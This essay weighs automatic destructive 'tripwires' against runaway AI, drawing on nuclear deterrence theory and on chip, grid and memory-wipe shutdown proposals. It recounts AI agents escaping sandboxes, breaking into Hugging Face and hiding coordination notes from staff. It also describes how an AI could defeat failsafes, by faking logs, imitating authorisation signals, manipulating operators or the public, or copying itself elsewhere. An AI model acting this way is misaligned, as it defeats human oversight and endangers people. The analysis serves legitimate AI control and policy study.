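# Could Doomsday Tripwires Against Runaway AI Ever Be Justified?

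## What a doomsday tripwire is and how a threat is meant to work

A doomsday tripwire is a response to runaway AI that a society commits to in advance and that would gravely damage the society itself. Runaway AI, called "loss of control" in official texts, means an AI system that is outside anyone's control and that people could bring back under control only by accepting great losses, if at all. The response might cut power to datacentres, bring down networks or wreck an electricity grid. Few people defend a fully automatic, destructive version, and little has been written about it, so much of the reasoning has to draw on older work on nuclear deterrence.

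Suppose a country has built a doomsday tripwire. Its monitoring network detects that a large AI model has copied itself onto rented servers in several cities, and that two shutdown orders from the developer have failed. Together, these facts meet a condition that the legislature wrote into law three years earlier. An automatic controller in a sealed building starts a ten-minute countdown, which nobody has a code to stop. Explosive charges then destroy the transformers that feed the country's datacentres, and the surrounding grid fails with them. The AI's servers stop, but so do card payments, phone networks and, once the generators run out of fuel, hospitals. Replacing the transformers takes many months.

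That story involves four design choices. One is the trigger, which includes the condition that sets off the response and the sensors or people that judge whether it has been met. The trigger could rely on a single alarm or a committee vote. Another choice is what the response destroys. *Dead-switches as AI safety tools*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a relatively mild design in which a mechanical timer works an electric switch that controls the power to a cluster of AI chips. If the damage is small and engineers can quickly reset the system, the device is a circuit breaker, not a doomsday tripwire.

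The builder also has to decide whether a person can stop the response. A kill switch usually waits for someone's order, while a dead man's switch acts unless someone regularly prevents it. The controller in the story works in neither way, because people have no further part once the trigger is met. Last, the builder can announce the device or hide it. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union has a machine that will end life on Earth in response to a nuclear attack, but has not yet told anyone, and an American bomber sets it off. Princeton University's *Guide to Strategies in Dr. Strangelove* (2004), a set of game theory course notes, calls the secrecy the machine's crucial flaw and says the Soviets should have announced the machine at once and invited American officials to inspect it.

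In AI policy, the word "tripwire" often has a much milder meaning. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) uses it for a level of ability in an AI model that should trigger agreed precautions. A developer whose model reaches that level must have specified protections in place or delay the model. One proposed tripwire is the ability to advise a non-expert on producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. By the time the paper appeared, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed frameworks of this kind. Crossing such a line delays a company and costs it money, but does not cut off anyone's electricity.

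### Deterrence and containment

A tripwire could serve two purposes that are easy to confuse, deterrence and containment. Deterrence prevents an act by making the actor expect a response that leaves it worse off, so it has succeeded if the tripwire never fires. Containment physically stops or limits an AI that is already out of control, whatever the AI expected, and it works only if the tripwire fires. The AI doesn't need to know about the tripwire for containment to work. Secrecy might even help, since an AI that knew where the circuit breakers were could arrange to run somewhere else.

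Deterrence needs an audience, and a tripwire has three possible ones: the AI itself, the people who build AI, and rival states. The AI can be deterred only if it can learn of the threat, expects the response to follow, and would lose something it values when the response came. A blackout would not deter an AI that is indifferent to its own survival and to everything that depends on the grid. The people who build AI, a more familiar target, live in the society that would lose power, and they can hold back long before any system escapes. A rival state's leaders may not much mind if another country wrecks its own grid, so a threat against them has to reach something of theirs. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed regime in which states threaten to sabotage one another's bids for AI dominance, is an example.

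Whether a tripwire needs a special mechanism depends on whether announcing it is a warning or a threat, a distinction the economist Thomas Schelling draws in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960). Someone who says he will call the police on a trespasser is describing what he would want to do anyway, and Schelling suggests calling this a warning. A threat is a promise to do something that one would plainly prefer not to do when the time came. If cutting the power would stop a runaway AI, and people would rather lose the grid than leave the AI running, then announcing the tripwire is a warning. The harder case is an AI that has already spread beyond the grid in question, because firing the tripwire would then add a blackout to the original disaster, and everyone could see that in advance.

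### Why a threat can be empty

A small game shows the difficulty. A government tells a company that it will cut the national grid if the company starts a forbidden training run. The company, the target of the threat, moves first, and the government then chooses whether to carry out the threat. Higher numbers are better.

| Outcome | Target | Threatener |
|---|---|---|
| The target complies | 5 | 10 |
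| The target defies; the threatener yields | 10 | 2 |
| The target defies; the threatener carries out the threat | 0 | 1 |

If the company defies the order, the government gets 2 by yielding and 1 by cutting the grid, so it yields. The company can predict this, so it defies and gets 10 instead of the 5 it would get by complying. The government ends with 2, although both sides know it would have got 10 if the company had believed the threat. More frightening language does not help, because the government would still prefer to yield once the company had defied it.

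If a device cuts the grid automatically in response to defiance, the government no longer has the last choice. Defiance now brings the company 0 instead of 10, so the company complies, the government gets 10, and the grid stays up. The government does better by removing one of its own options than it could with both. This is an example of precommitment, which means binding oneself now to a later action by removing or penalising the alternatives. A threat is credible if its target believes the response will follow, and precommitment is one way to create that belief.

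Schelling gives several ways to commit to a threat without a machine. A driver can go too fast to stop, so the other car has to give way. A government can hand the decision to an agent whose salary or reputation depends on carrying the threat out. It can also make the penalty for backing down so large that even a ruinous response looks better. In each case the threatener leaves the other side with what lawyers call the "last clear chance" to avoid the accident.

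The threat has to stay binding even after it has failed to deter, when its purpose has gone and both sides would like a way out. Schelling therefore advises leaving as little room as possible for judgment and tying the threat to visible acts instead of intentions, even if that makes it somewhat arbitrary. One might, for example, punish carrying weapons and not only using them. A tripwire designer following this advice would write "copies itself to an unlicensed server" into the trigger and leave out "tries to escape". Precision has a drawback, though. The Princeton notes point out that a machine set to react only to a large enough attack invites "salami tactics", a series of attacks each too small to set it off. They also say that giving a person an override removes the automatic response that made the threat believable.

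### How reliable the response has to be

Real devices may fail. Let *w* be the probability that the automatic response works, meaning that it fires after defiance and hurts the target. If the company defies the threat, it gets 0 with probability *w* and 10 otherwise, an average of 10(1 − *w*). If it complies, it gets 5. The device therefore deters only if 10(1 − *w*) is less than 5, which requires *w* to be above one half. The company will decide based on its own estimate of *w*, which may be well below the engineers'.

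Schelling's general version sets the target's payoff at 0 for complying, 1 for getting away with defiance and −*X* if the response comes, which gives a threshold of 1/(1 + *X*). In the company's case the possible gain and the possible loss are both 5, so *X* is 1 and the threshold is one half. If the company would lose 45 points instead of 5, *X* would be 9 and a one-in-ten chance of a working device would be about enough. Much of the attraction of very destructive threats is that they can deter even when the response is less reliable.

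The threatener's own potential losses, however, weigh against making the threat. In the table, carrying out the threat is only slightly worse for the government than yielding, which understates the harm of blacking out a country. If that payoff were −1,000 instead of 1, and the response were certain to follow defiance, the government would get 10 if the threat succeeded and −1,000 if it failed, compared with 2 if it made no threat. The threat would then be worth making only if the chance of failure were below about 0.8 per cent.

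Schelling says such failures can happen because the threatener misjudges what the target wants, the message does not get through, or the target can no longer comply. His remedy is a "fractional" threat, which makes the response to defiance a risk rather than a certainty. If the response follows defiance only slightly more than half the time, the company still complies, and the government can tolerate a failure rate of about 1.6 per cent, twice what it could tolerate if the response were certain. This treats the chance of failure as independent of how likely the response is, which Schelling calls a somewhat special assumption. Even if a threat that was certain to be carried out after defiance deterred perfectly, it would not be worth making if the chance of the response accidentally hitting a compliant target, over the threat's whole life, were more than about 0.8 per cent. Schelling compares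 such a threat to a guard dog that may also bite people who do not trespass.

During the Cold War, the United States stationed troops in Europe as a trip wire, to convince Soviet leaders that a war there would involve America whether or not it wanted to fight. Schelling compared this to a graduated series of wires, each attached to a chance mechanism, rather than a wire certain to set off all-out war. The daily probability of detonation would rise as the enemy moved from one wire to the next. He thought the threat was believable because nobody, including the Americans, could be sure of keeping a limited war limited.

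He also favoured breaking a threat into instalments where possible, because carrying out the first few shows that the rest will follow. A device could do this by cutting off one datacentre at the first violation and a region at the fifth, but not if its only response is to destroy the grid.

### Kahn's Doomsday Machine

The best-known design for a fully automatic threat comes from the 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War* by Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Air Force Magazine reprinted the passage as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014). Kahn asked readers to assume that for, say, $10 billion a country could build a device whose only function is to destroy all human life. It might sit thousands of feet underground, out of reach of attack, with a computer linking it to hundreds of sensors across the United States. The computer would set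 off the device if five nuclear bombs exploded over the country. Kahn presented the idea as a caricature to expose how people were already thinking about nuclear war.

Wohlstetter (2010), in *Herman Kahn*, a compendium of Kahn's writings, lists six properties Kahn wanted in a deterrent: frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, non-accident-prone and controllable. The machine does well on the first three. It is frightening because it threatens to kill everyone, inexorable because a protected computer controls the response, and persuasive because its rule leaves no room for second thoughts. Kahn considered coding errors an important technical worry, but in a fuller text of the passage on Quotewise's *Herman Kahn* page, he credits the machine with minimising "accidents or miscalculations".

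The cost is less clear. In a text published by the Chicago broadcaster WTTW, Daniel Ellsberg, a former RAND colleague of Kahn's, recalled that Kahn thought the device would be relatively cheap and could be ready within ten years. Yet Kahn expected it to be expensive enough to attract budget scrutiny it could never pass.

The doomsday machine fails on control, which Kahn considered decisive. However well it deters, deterrence may still fail, and this failure "kills too many people and kills them too automatically." Kahn still objected when the computer was removed and leaders had reliable command of the device. He doubted that the United States or NATO would spend billions to give a few individuals that kind of power over the entire world. He thought most decision-makers would rather accept a large risk of surprise attack, or accommodate an enemy to the point of surrender. Governments did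 avoid the pure form. The Soviet system Perimeter, which some called a doomsday machine, kept human safeguards.

A variant that Kahn called the Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine comes closer to a tripwire for AI. Its computer would monitor world affairs and blow up the world if the Soviet Union committed any act on a published list. Kahn expected the Soviets to rush to build their own machine with their own list, and the first paragraph of each list would probably forbid the other side from having one. He added that many people would consider building such a machine more provocative than anything short of an attack.

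His machine differs from a doomsday tripwire in an important way, because it could only deter. Once the five bombs had gone off, firing it would save nobody. A tripwire that cut an AI's power might still do some good after deterrence had failed, if the AI depended on that power and could not run anywhere else.

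## The automatic devices that have been proposed

No published plan describes a machine like Kahn's for use against AI in engineering detail. The automatic devices proposed so far are mostly dead man's switches on power or computing, and engineers could usually restore service afterwards. Some still come close to a doomsday tripwire, because a cut that does little harm at one site could be disastrous at every site at once.

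### A weekly worldwide power cut

Ben Rosenfeld's *Proposal for an Automatic AI Circuit Breaker System* (Substack, September 2026) describes the plan that would affect ordinary life the most. It would put a simple mechanical breaker, with no internet connection, on the power supply of datacentres and server farms above a certain storage capacity, major internet providers and mobile carriers, and large network nodes, including those run by governments and private institutions. Every breaker would trip once a week, at the same moment worldwide, unless the site's operator had prevented it in the preceding three hours.

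Rosenfeld would start with software switches protected by cryptography and move to mechanical ones as they were built. An international body would set minimum standards, and each country would enforce them through its own laws and inspections. He compares the system to laboratory sprinklers that go off unless someone overrides them. He thinks an international arms race keeps AI companies from slowing down on their own, so he counts it as an advantage that his system would not require them to.

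The breakers trip if the operators are dead, absent or locked out, or if the operators deliberately let the time run out. The breakers have no sensor to detect runaway AI. Rosenfeld suggests that the plan could also deter AIs from attacking the operators, because the AIs would learn of the system and "might hesitate before eliminating the hands they need to keep the power on."

Containing an AI that leaves the operators alive is harder. Someone has to recognise the emergency and persuade thousands of operators not to renew. Each operator who complied would black out their own customers, and would achieve little if most other sites stayed on. Rosenfeld concedes that people might not see an emergency coming, or might not follow the protocol in response. He also concedes that AIs could acquire physical bodies and use them to keep the power on or restore it, although he thinks such a plot would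 be hard to hide today.

A technician can reset the breaker if one site shuts down, but if every site shut down together, engineers would have to restart the world's networks without phones or internet to coordinate the work. Rosenfeld expects a similar problem, since he wants older broadcast systems kept in working order for an internet shutdown.

### Missed renewals and the time between cuts

Under this system, a site would go dark if its operator forgot a renewal. Suppose the system covers 1,000 sites and each operator mistakenly misses only one weekly renewal in 10,000, or about one every 192 years. The 1,000 sites need 52,000 renewals a year, so about five sites a year would still go dark by mistake, and one of them could be a mobile carrier with millions of customers. Rosenfeld's categories probably cover far more than 1,000 sites. With 10,000, the same error rate would cause about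 one mistaken blackout a week.

A second operator at each site could make accidental blackouts much rarer. If either person could renew, and the two made mistakes independently at the same rate, 1,000 sites would suffer one accidental blackout in about 1,900 years. But a storm, an epidemic or a wrongly set clock could stop both people at once. Each extra operator also increases the risk that someone will renew during a real emergency, out of habit or because the AI has deceived them.

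The weekly schedule also leaves an escaped AI a lot of time. If the operators renew three hours before a cut and the AI kills them or locks them out right afterwards, the power stays on for seven days and three hours. An AI that knew the schedule could choose that moment. Daily cuts would reduce the longest delay before a cut to 27 hours, but at the same error rate the number of sites that lose power by mistake would rise from about five a year to about 36.

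AI agents have already broken into another company's systems in less than a week. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during cybersecurity tests in July 2026. On 8 July the agents regained internet access they were not supposed to have, and by 12 July they had administrator-level control of several Hugging Face computing clusters. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to uncover their activity. Any weekly schedule would have included at least one cut between 8 and 19 July, but OpenAI's operators would presumably have renewed as usual because they did not know what the agents were doing.

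That incident also weakens the case for starting with software switches. The agents exploited previously unknown flaws and forged administrator credentials, and an AI would need similar abilities to keep such a switch from firing.

Weekly renewal could also become a habit. After two years an operator would have renewed about a hundred times, probably without ever having had a reason not to. *AI Takeover Failsafes*, an online table of sixteen ways to stop an AI takeover, warns that people who must approve an AI's decisions can become "rubber stamps". Weekly renewal is especially prone to this because it proves that someone was present, but not that they checked anything first.

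*Dead-switches as AI safety tools*, the forum post with the mechanical timer, also uses a one-week limit, but only for a single cluster of chips. Its author prefers a dead man's switch to a device that watches for warning signs, because the switch fires by default and nobody has to detect the threat. This works only if the operator stops resetting the timer when something is wrong. If an AI has escaped without anyone noticing, the operator will reset the timer as usual and the switch won't fire.

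The author concedes that a powerful superintelligence could get around any switch people build, and recommends the device for its weaker predecessors. One commenter points out that the switch works only while the model stays on hardware fitted with it, so people must also prevent the AI from copying itself elsewhere or persuading someone to copy it. Another worries that whoever controls the switch could use it to blackmail the AI.

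### Permission built into chips

A dead man's switch built into a chip would stay with the hardware wherever it was moved. The most developed design, in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025), would scatter thousands of small "security blocks" across each AI chip. Each block controls a simple but essential function, such as addition or data routing, and has an allowance that starts at zero whenever the chip powers on.

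To get an allowance, the block generates a single-use random number, which the chip's owner sends to an authoriser. The authoriser uses a secret key to sign a licence for that number. The block checks the signature and, if it is valid, tops up the allowance. Each operation uses up one unit, and when the allowance reaches zero, the block stops the function it controls. Since each licence fits only one random number, nobody can reuse an old licence.

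Petrie chose a dead man's switch because an "off" signal cannot reliably reach chips that someone has hidden, shielded and disconnected from the internet. To use a chip without permission, an attacker would have to disable most of its blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Ten thousand blocks would take up only about 0.5 per cent of the area of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

The design mainly targets people who use stolen or diverted chips, although Petrie also gives loss of control as a reason for it. A runaway AI on licensed chips would keep running until the authoriser refused the next licence. Someone would still have to notice the problem, as in Rosenfeld's plan, but then one authoriser, or a few who must agree, could stop many chips without persuading every site operator.

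Petrie acknowledges several risks. A network failure could prevent legitimate chips from renewing their licences, so he suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or physical delivery as a fallback. Longer licences, though, also give a runaway AI longer to operate. Flaws in the blocks could disable chips that ought to work. If an attacker destroyed every copy of the signing keys, the chips would shut down permanently instead of reversibly, so Petrie proposes keeping encrypted backups in several places. Such chips would take years to design and still longer to replace the ones already in use.

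Two earlier, related schemes aim to let governments halt large AI training runs without requiring the chips to be destroyed. The Center for New American Security, a think tank, proposed an "operating license" for AI chips in 2024, according to Axios's *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap, Thorsteinson and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that count their own calculations and shut down or slow severely when a licensed budget runs out.

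*AI Takeover Failsafes* lists a destructive version, in which AI hardware destroys itself when a human authorisation signal stops. In the paper's table, this version has a strong deterrent effect, since an AI that wanted to keep running would have a reason to protect human oversight. The table also lists ways an AI could defeat the device, such as imitating the signal, corrupting the people who send it, or having robots manufacture hardware that lacks the device. If the device fired, logistics, medical equipment, finance and communications could all fail together, and sooner than they would if the power grid were shut down.

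Self-destruction seems to add little to containment, because a chip that halts has already stopped computing for the AI. Destroying the chip would help if the AI could later forge a licence and restart it, but society would lose the chip every time the device triggered, even in a false alarm. The stronger argument for destruction is deterrence, because an AI that expected to regain the hardware later might not be deterred by a temporary halt.

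### Datacentres that cannot run without people

Another proposal is to build datacentres that need regular human work to operate, so that an AI which destroyed people would also destroy itself. This is already partly true. If everyone disappeared tomorrow, the power stations, cooling systems and datacentres would eventually break down without maintenance, and today's AI systems would stop. The proposal is to preserve this dependence by designing datacentres around tasks that only people can do and by being slow to hand critical infrastructure over to AI. Governments would also need to control who makes AI chips and where they go, or an AI could move to a datacentre that doesn't need human work.

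This avoids the empty threat problem, because the AI's machines stop when there is nobody left to run them. Nobody has to store explosives under a building or write a trigger into law. Accidents are still possible, since a strike or an epidemic could leave a datacentre without staff. But a gradual loss of service would give people some time to respond.

However, this protection only gives an AI a reason to keep some people alive, not to obey them. It could pay, deceive or threaten the people it needed, who might be a tiny fraction of humanity, or wait until it no longer needed anyone. *AI Takeover Failsafes* estimates that in ten to twenty years robots will be able to maintain energy and supply chains without people, and treats this as the most important threshold for every plan that relies on cutting power. Preserving the dependence beyond that point would mean keeping useful robots out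 of power stations and datacentres worldwide, which would become more expensive as the robots improved.

### The Kill-ASI switch

*Principles for new ASI Safety Paradigms* (Wittkotter and Yampolskiy, 2021) proposes a "Kill-ASI" switch, which is meant to remove an artificial superintelligence (ASI), a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human abilities, from the memory of every device on Earth. The switch targets memory because cutting the power does not erase an AI, which can restart from its stored files when the machines come back on.

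Every computer, phone and storage device would contain security hardware that its main processor could not alter. A kill signal could arrive by worldwide radio broadcast or over the internet. A local dead man's switch would also fire if the device stopped receiving a regular "All-OK" signal, in case an AI had killed or bribed the people authorized to send the kill signal. In either case, the device would enter a safe mode that shuts out the AI, and it could wipe the AI's code and watch for surviving copies trying to return. Ideally, the device's owner would notice no difference.

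The plan is meant to be non-destructive only for devices that have the hardware. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy say the law must allow all other devices to be destroyed if humanity's survival is at stake. This could mean destroying a great many devices, since even old computers and memory sticks could hide a copy of the AI. The plan also offers a peaceful alternative in the form of a "shelter", probably run by a state, where law-abiding AIs could keep backups and survive a general purge. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy hope this would persuade hidden AIs to come forward.

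Wittkotter and Yampolskiy want the switch to deter an AI as well as contain it, which they say requires that it be very likely to kill the AI and that its side effects be acceptable. But they predict that an AI would respond by trying to disable the switch, acquiring its own means of destroying humanity so that each side deterred the other, or moving somewhere people could not reach. They think its easiest route would be to manipulate public opinion until people chose to turn the switch off. A dead man's switch would not protect against this, because the officials dismantling it would still be alive and in office, and would believe they were doing the right thing.

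*An open response to Wittkotter and Yampolskiy*, a forum post, disputes almost every step of a companion paper on the switch. The critic argues that an AI could watch through a security camera as someone typed a password, then have a robot retype it to keep the "All-OK" signal going. The critic also objects that no signal can wipe a disconnected hard drive and that information can survive on paper. In one imagined case, a small solar-powered computer that a farmer used to count sheep is still in a field after the farmer's death, and nobody else knows it is there.

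The critic objects more broadly that a civilisation able to coordinate all this would be competent enough not to release a dangerous superintelligence. That goes a little too far, as a careful world might still want insurance against one careless company. The examples are a stronger objection to the plan, because Kill-ASI has to reach nearly every copy of the AI, which can survive through just one.

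### Weapons as bargaining power

The proposals closest to Kahn's machine come from internet forums, and at least one of them is partly a joke. *Surrendering with dignity* assumes that humanity will fail to make AI safe and proposes negotiating terms under which the AI gets the universe and people get Iceland. For leverage, humanity would put nuclear weapons on dead man's switches and develop a device to destroy the Earth's magnetic field, so that increased cosmic radiation would corrupt computer memory. The plan follows the example of Switzerland, which placed explosives in important tunnels and bridges before the Second World War in case Germany invaded.

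The serious idea in the Swiss comparison is that a defender who cannot win may still be able to make victory not worth the attacker's effort. But the Swiss charges would have destroyed routes that an invader wanted to use, and most of the population could have survived the explosions. Nuclear weapons would kill the people they were meant to protect, and might do little to an AI whose copies were far away. The post acknowledges that an AI might be just as likely to use the devices against people, but sets the problem aside as "inconvenient to my argument". The problem is real, because weapons rigged to go off without human orders would be attractive to an AI that could imitate or block their signals.

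*Strategies to prevent AI annihilation* proposes something similar in earnest. Before a superintelligence existed, doctors would implant switches in randomly chosen people. If those people died in a way that was unlikely in normal life but likely in an AI attack, the switches would set off nuclear bombs, electromagnetic pulse devices or anything else that would cause enough havoc. Choosing the people at random is meant to prevent the AI from knowing whose death would trigger the response.

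The post's argument is that keeping humanity alive and happy would take few of the resources of an AI able to explore space, so even a modest expected loss from the switches should make the AI prefer to spare people. This assumes that its only options are sparing people or triggering the weapons. It might instead find the implants, disarm the weapons, or take control without killing anyone. The trigger would also have to distinguish an AI attack from a war, a pandemic or a major earthquake, all of which can kill many people in unusual ways. Like Kahn's machine, this one could only deter, and if it fired it would kill many of those who had survived the attack.

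### What governments and laboratories have adopted

No government or AI laboratory is publicly known to have adopted an automatic destructive device against runaway AI. The closest thing a state has built is Perimeter, which the Soviet Union developed to guarantee a nuclear launch if its leaders were incapacitated, according to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025). It was meant to deter a nuclear attack. For AI, lawmakers have asked only for the ability to stop a system. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes a California bill that would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", and DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports on a bill in Congress to give the US government a kill switch.

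Researchers who want governments to have an off switch for AI say the idea is unfinished. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) list the switch's detailed design, who should control it and when to use it among their open questions, and say that current plans lack a concrete goal. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes emergency shutdown as fairly simple if the AI is confined to known datacentres, but warns that tracking down one that has spread could be "very difficult or effectively impossible".

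Companies have built smaller tools. Axios found no "red button" that could turn off AI as a whole. The software company Salesforce sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that stops AI agents and blocks the credentials they need, but an operator has to use it. Anthropic uses AI to monitor its own models for sabotage. It tested its monitors on 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. Twenty of the attacks went undetected in all ten runs, and only eight were caught in all ten. An automatic device that relied on monitors like these would often fail to fire.

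OpenAI has come closest to an automatic response. Since the Hugging Face incident, its most severe alerts have paged staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The default is therefore to stop, but a person still has to give the order. OpenAI says its end goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". These would act without a human decision, as a doomsday tripwire does, but they would halt the company's own AI activity and leave the hardware intact.

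## The case for building an automatic destructive device

OpenAI's planned autonomous shutdown would stop the company's own systems and leave everyone else's power on. A defender of the doomsday tripwire wants something much more drastic, reasoning that a country can rebuild a power grid but people may never regain control from an AI that has taken over. The best case for the device has to draw on writers who mostly want something milder.

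There are three reasons to take the decision away from people: they may lack the will to wreck their own economy, events may move too fast for them to respond, and a capable AI could persuade, deceive or coerce whoever would give the order. These reasons support making the response automatic, but showing that it must also be destructive takes a separate argument.

### Whether people would give the order

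An official might have to decide whether to shut down a national power grid because her engineers think there is a 1 per cent chance that an AI is taking over the world and that a blackout would stop it. The blackout would kill a million people. If a takeover would kill all eight billion, shutting down the grid would save 80 million lives on average, eighty times as many as the blackout would kill. But in 99 cases out of 100 she would kill a million people for nothing, and everyone would know she had done it. Waiting an hour for better evidence would look responsible, and so would waiting another hour after that, so she might keep putting off the decision.

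The remedy is to decide before an emergency happens. *Dead-switches as AI safety tools* gives a political reason to think people would agree to this. It predicts that the leading AI companies would refuse a yearly pause for a government audit but might accept an audit within a month of a major incident, because they don't expect such an incident. Similarly, investors and developers who trust their models have little reason to fear a dead man's switch, so the same confidence that would make them slow to act in a crisis makes it easier to bind them beforehand.

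This argument works less well for a destructive device. It reassures companies partly because they can reset a switch that fires by mistake, but nobody can reset a transformer that has blown up. A company with complete faith in its own AI might still worry that a faulty sensor or a competitor's model would set off the device.

There is some evidence on whether companies will stop at their own expense. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), lists commercial and legal concerns among the reasons a developer might refuse to act. Yet OpenAI halted its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach (Fortune, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). After an AI agent got online from a training environment on 20 September, the company paused all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models (Stan, *OpenAI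 took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, 2026).

So the argument from will is too strong if it means that nobody will ever stop. But each pause followed an incident that was already over, and OpenAI could end it at any time. It would be far harder for a government to black out its own country.

### How fast people can act

The September incident also shows that staff can take much longer to stop an agent than to notice a problem. The agent found a gap in the network filtering around its training environment and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. An alert fired about 12 minutes after the first successful query, and a member of staff acknowledged it three minutes later. According to Stan, staff ended the run by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. An automatic device is meant to remove the delay between noticing a problem and stopping the agent.

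OpenAI already had an automatic stop, which it expected to end the training run, but the stop failed and people had to step in. The incident favours automation only if engineers can build a more reliable stop, and that stop would have to work in an event they could never fully rehearse.

Governments would probably be slower than companies. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could quickly and lawfully cut the power to an escaped AI. If private firms didn't act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go to court. They might also fail to agree in time that anyone had lost control. A law with a fixed trigger would settle years ahead both whether the power may be cut and what counts as a loss of control.

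However, a legislature could settle the legal question by authorising a named official to cut the power on stated evidence, which would keep a person in charge. Replacing that official with an automatic device helps only if the minutes or hours she would take to act are too long. Colgan and colleagues also acknowledge that people might quickly disregard the legal obstacles in a civilisational emergency, which is the situation the tripwire is meant for.

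Noticing the problem is often the slowest step. Fortune reports that the agents behind the Hugging Face breach worked together for months beforehand, leaving secret notes on a message board that OpenAI's employees didn't know about. A faster response would have helped during those months only if the trigger could detect what the staff had missed. According to Axios, OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach, which is enough time for a person to act. The argument from speed is therefore strongest for an AI that shows no sign of trouble until shortly before people can no longer stop it, but a sensor is also least likely to catch that kind of AI.

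### Whether an AI could influence the person with the switch

Colgan and colleagues describe six escalating responses to an out-of-control AI, starting with monitoring and ending with cutting its site off from the grid. The last matters only when the others have failed. They could fail because the developer won't act, because the developer can't act, because the AI has turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against it, or because nobody can agree quickly enough that there is an emergency. A capable AI could cause any of these failures by manipulating the people involved. If all four happened together, the AI would be a more likely cause than bad luck.

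Their example is a mid-sized firm that adapts a licensed AI model for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented datacentre capacity. Over several weeks, the agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems, and starts extracting payments that it presents as consulting fees. It also feeds the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. Even a brave and quick-witted manager would not intervene, because she would see no reason to.

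An automatic device leaves no official for the AI to bribe or frighten at the last moment. Datacentres that cannot run without people share this advantage. *Lessons from the Cold War*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares relying on such datacentres to holding a grenade with no safety pin, and suggests that they might leave less room for miscalculation than nuclear deterrence, which needs someone to retaliate.

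False logs, though, can fool a sensor as well as a manager. The argument from manipulation favours a device only if faking the evidence its trigger relies on is harder than deceiving people. The AI could also manipulate people before an emergency, including the engineers who design the trigger or the legislators who can repeal it. Automation protects the decision made during an emergency, but it gives the AI more reason to influence every earlier decision about the device.

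### Why the damage might have to last

The arguments so far could equally support an automatic circuit breaker that does no lasting harm. The reasons for building a destructive device instead are the same as those for self-destructing chips. An AI might undo a temporary halt, or might not be deterred by the threat of one.

*AI Takeover Failsafes* sorts its sixteen measures into those that preserve modern civilisation and those that accept its collapse but preserve humanity. Shutting down the power grid, destroying datacentres and using electromagnetic pulses are in the second group. A supporter of these measures need only believe that extinction or permanent subjection would be worse than the collapse of civilisation, and that the gentler measures may fail.

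The companion forum post, *AI takeover failsafes and their counters*, gives a reason to build the device early. It rates destroying selected datacentres as viable now, but only briefly, because an AI could later spread across enough machines worldwide and fall back on consumer hardware. Cutting the internet's main lines is also viable now, but becoming less so as satellite networks and offline AI improve. Hardware dead man's switches are viable if people install them in advance.

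These ratings are one author's judgments, but if they are roughly right, they also count against a permanent device. Explosives under a transformer might offer some protection for a few years, then none once the AI no longer depended on that grid, but they could still go off by accident. A careful defender would therefore want the device to have an expiry date and a reliable way to dismantle it that an AI could not use.

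### What a threat can buy

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, gives a formal account of what people gain by being able to hurt an AI. The paper treats the relationship as a bargain over one unit of resources, of which people get a share *x* and the AI gets the remaining 1 − *x*. Four quantities describe the AI's position:

- **Capability, κ (kappa),** is how much the AI achieves of its own goal with each unit of resources.
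- **Independence, θ (theta),** is the fraction of its productivity that the AI keeps if people get too little to sustain their labour, institutions and infrastructure. At 0 the AI depends on people completely, and at 1 it doesn't need them.
- **Alignment, α (alpha),** is the weight the AI gives to human welfare rather than its own goal, from 0 to 1.
- **The cost people can impose, γ (gamma),** is what the AI loses if bargaining fails, as a share of the most it could produce.

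An AI that is fully independent (θ = 1) and does not care about people (α = 0) produces κ(1 − *x*) if it leaves them a share *x*. If bargaining fails, it has all the resources but suffers the damage, and ends up with κ(1 − γ). It prefers the deal only when *x* is smaller than γ, so the largest share people can get depends on how much they can damage the AI.

The share of resources people need to be as well off as they were before AI depends on *s*, which measures how productive resources have become in human hands. If people hold a share *x* of resources, their welfare is 1 − e^(−*sx*). Before AI, they held all the resources and *s* was 1, so their welfare was 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. They return to that level when *sx* equals 1, so they need a share of 1/*s*. If AI has made resources four times as productive, people need a quarter of them. A deal can then leave them better off than before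 AI only if they can threaten the AI with a loss of more than a quarter of its maximum output.

Suppose the AI could produce 100 units with all the resources, or 75 if it left people a quarter of them. If the tripwire would destroy 30 units, refusing to share would leave the AI with 70, so it would rather share. If the tripwire would destroy only 20, refusing would leave it with 80, and people couldn't get their quarter. An AI that goes by average losses would treat a device that works half the time as half as destructive, so that device would have to threaten more than half of the AI's output to secure the same quarter.

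Mohseni recommends that people preserve their ability to impose losses on AI, because it is the only leverage they have left once AI no longer depends on them. The paper does not propose a doomsday tripwire. Because γ is the loss that would actually follow if bargaining failed, a threat that people would not carry out does not increase it. A defender of tripwires would therefore argue for precommitment.

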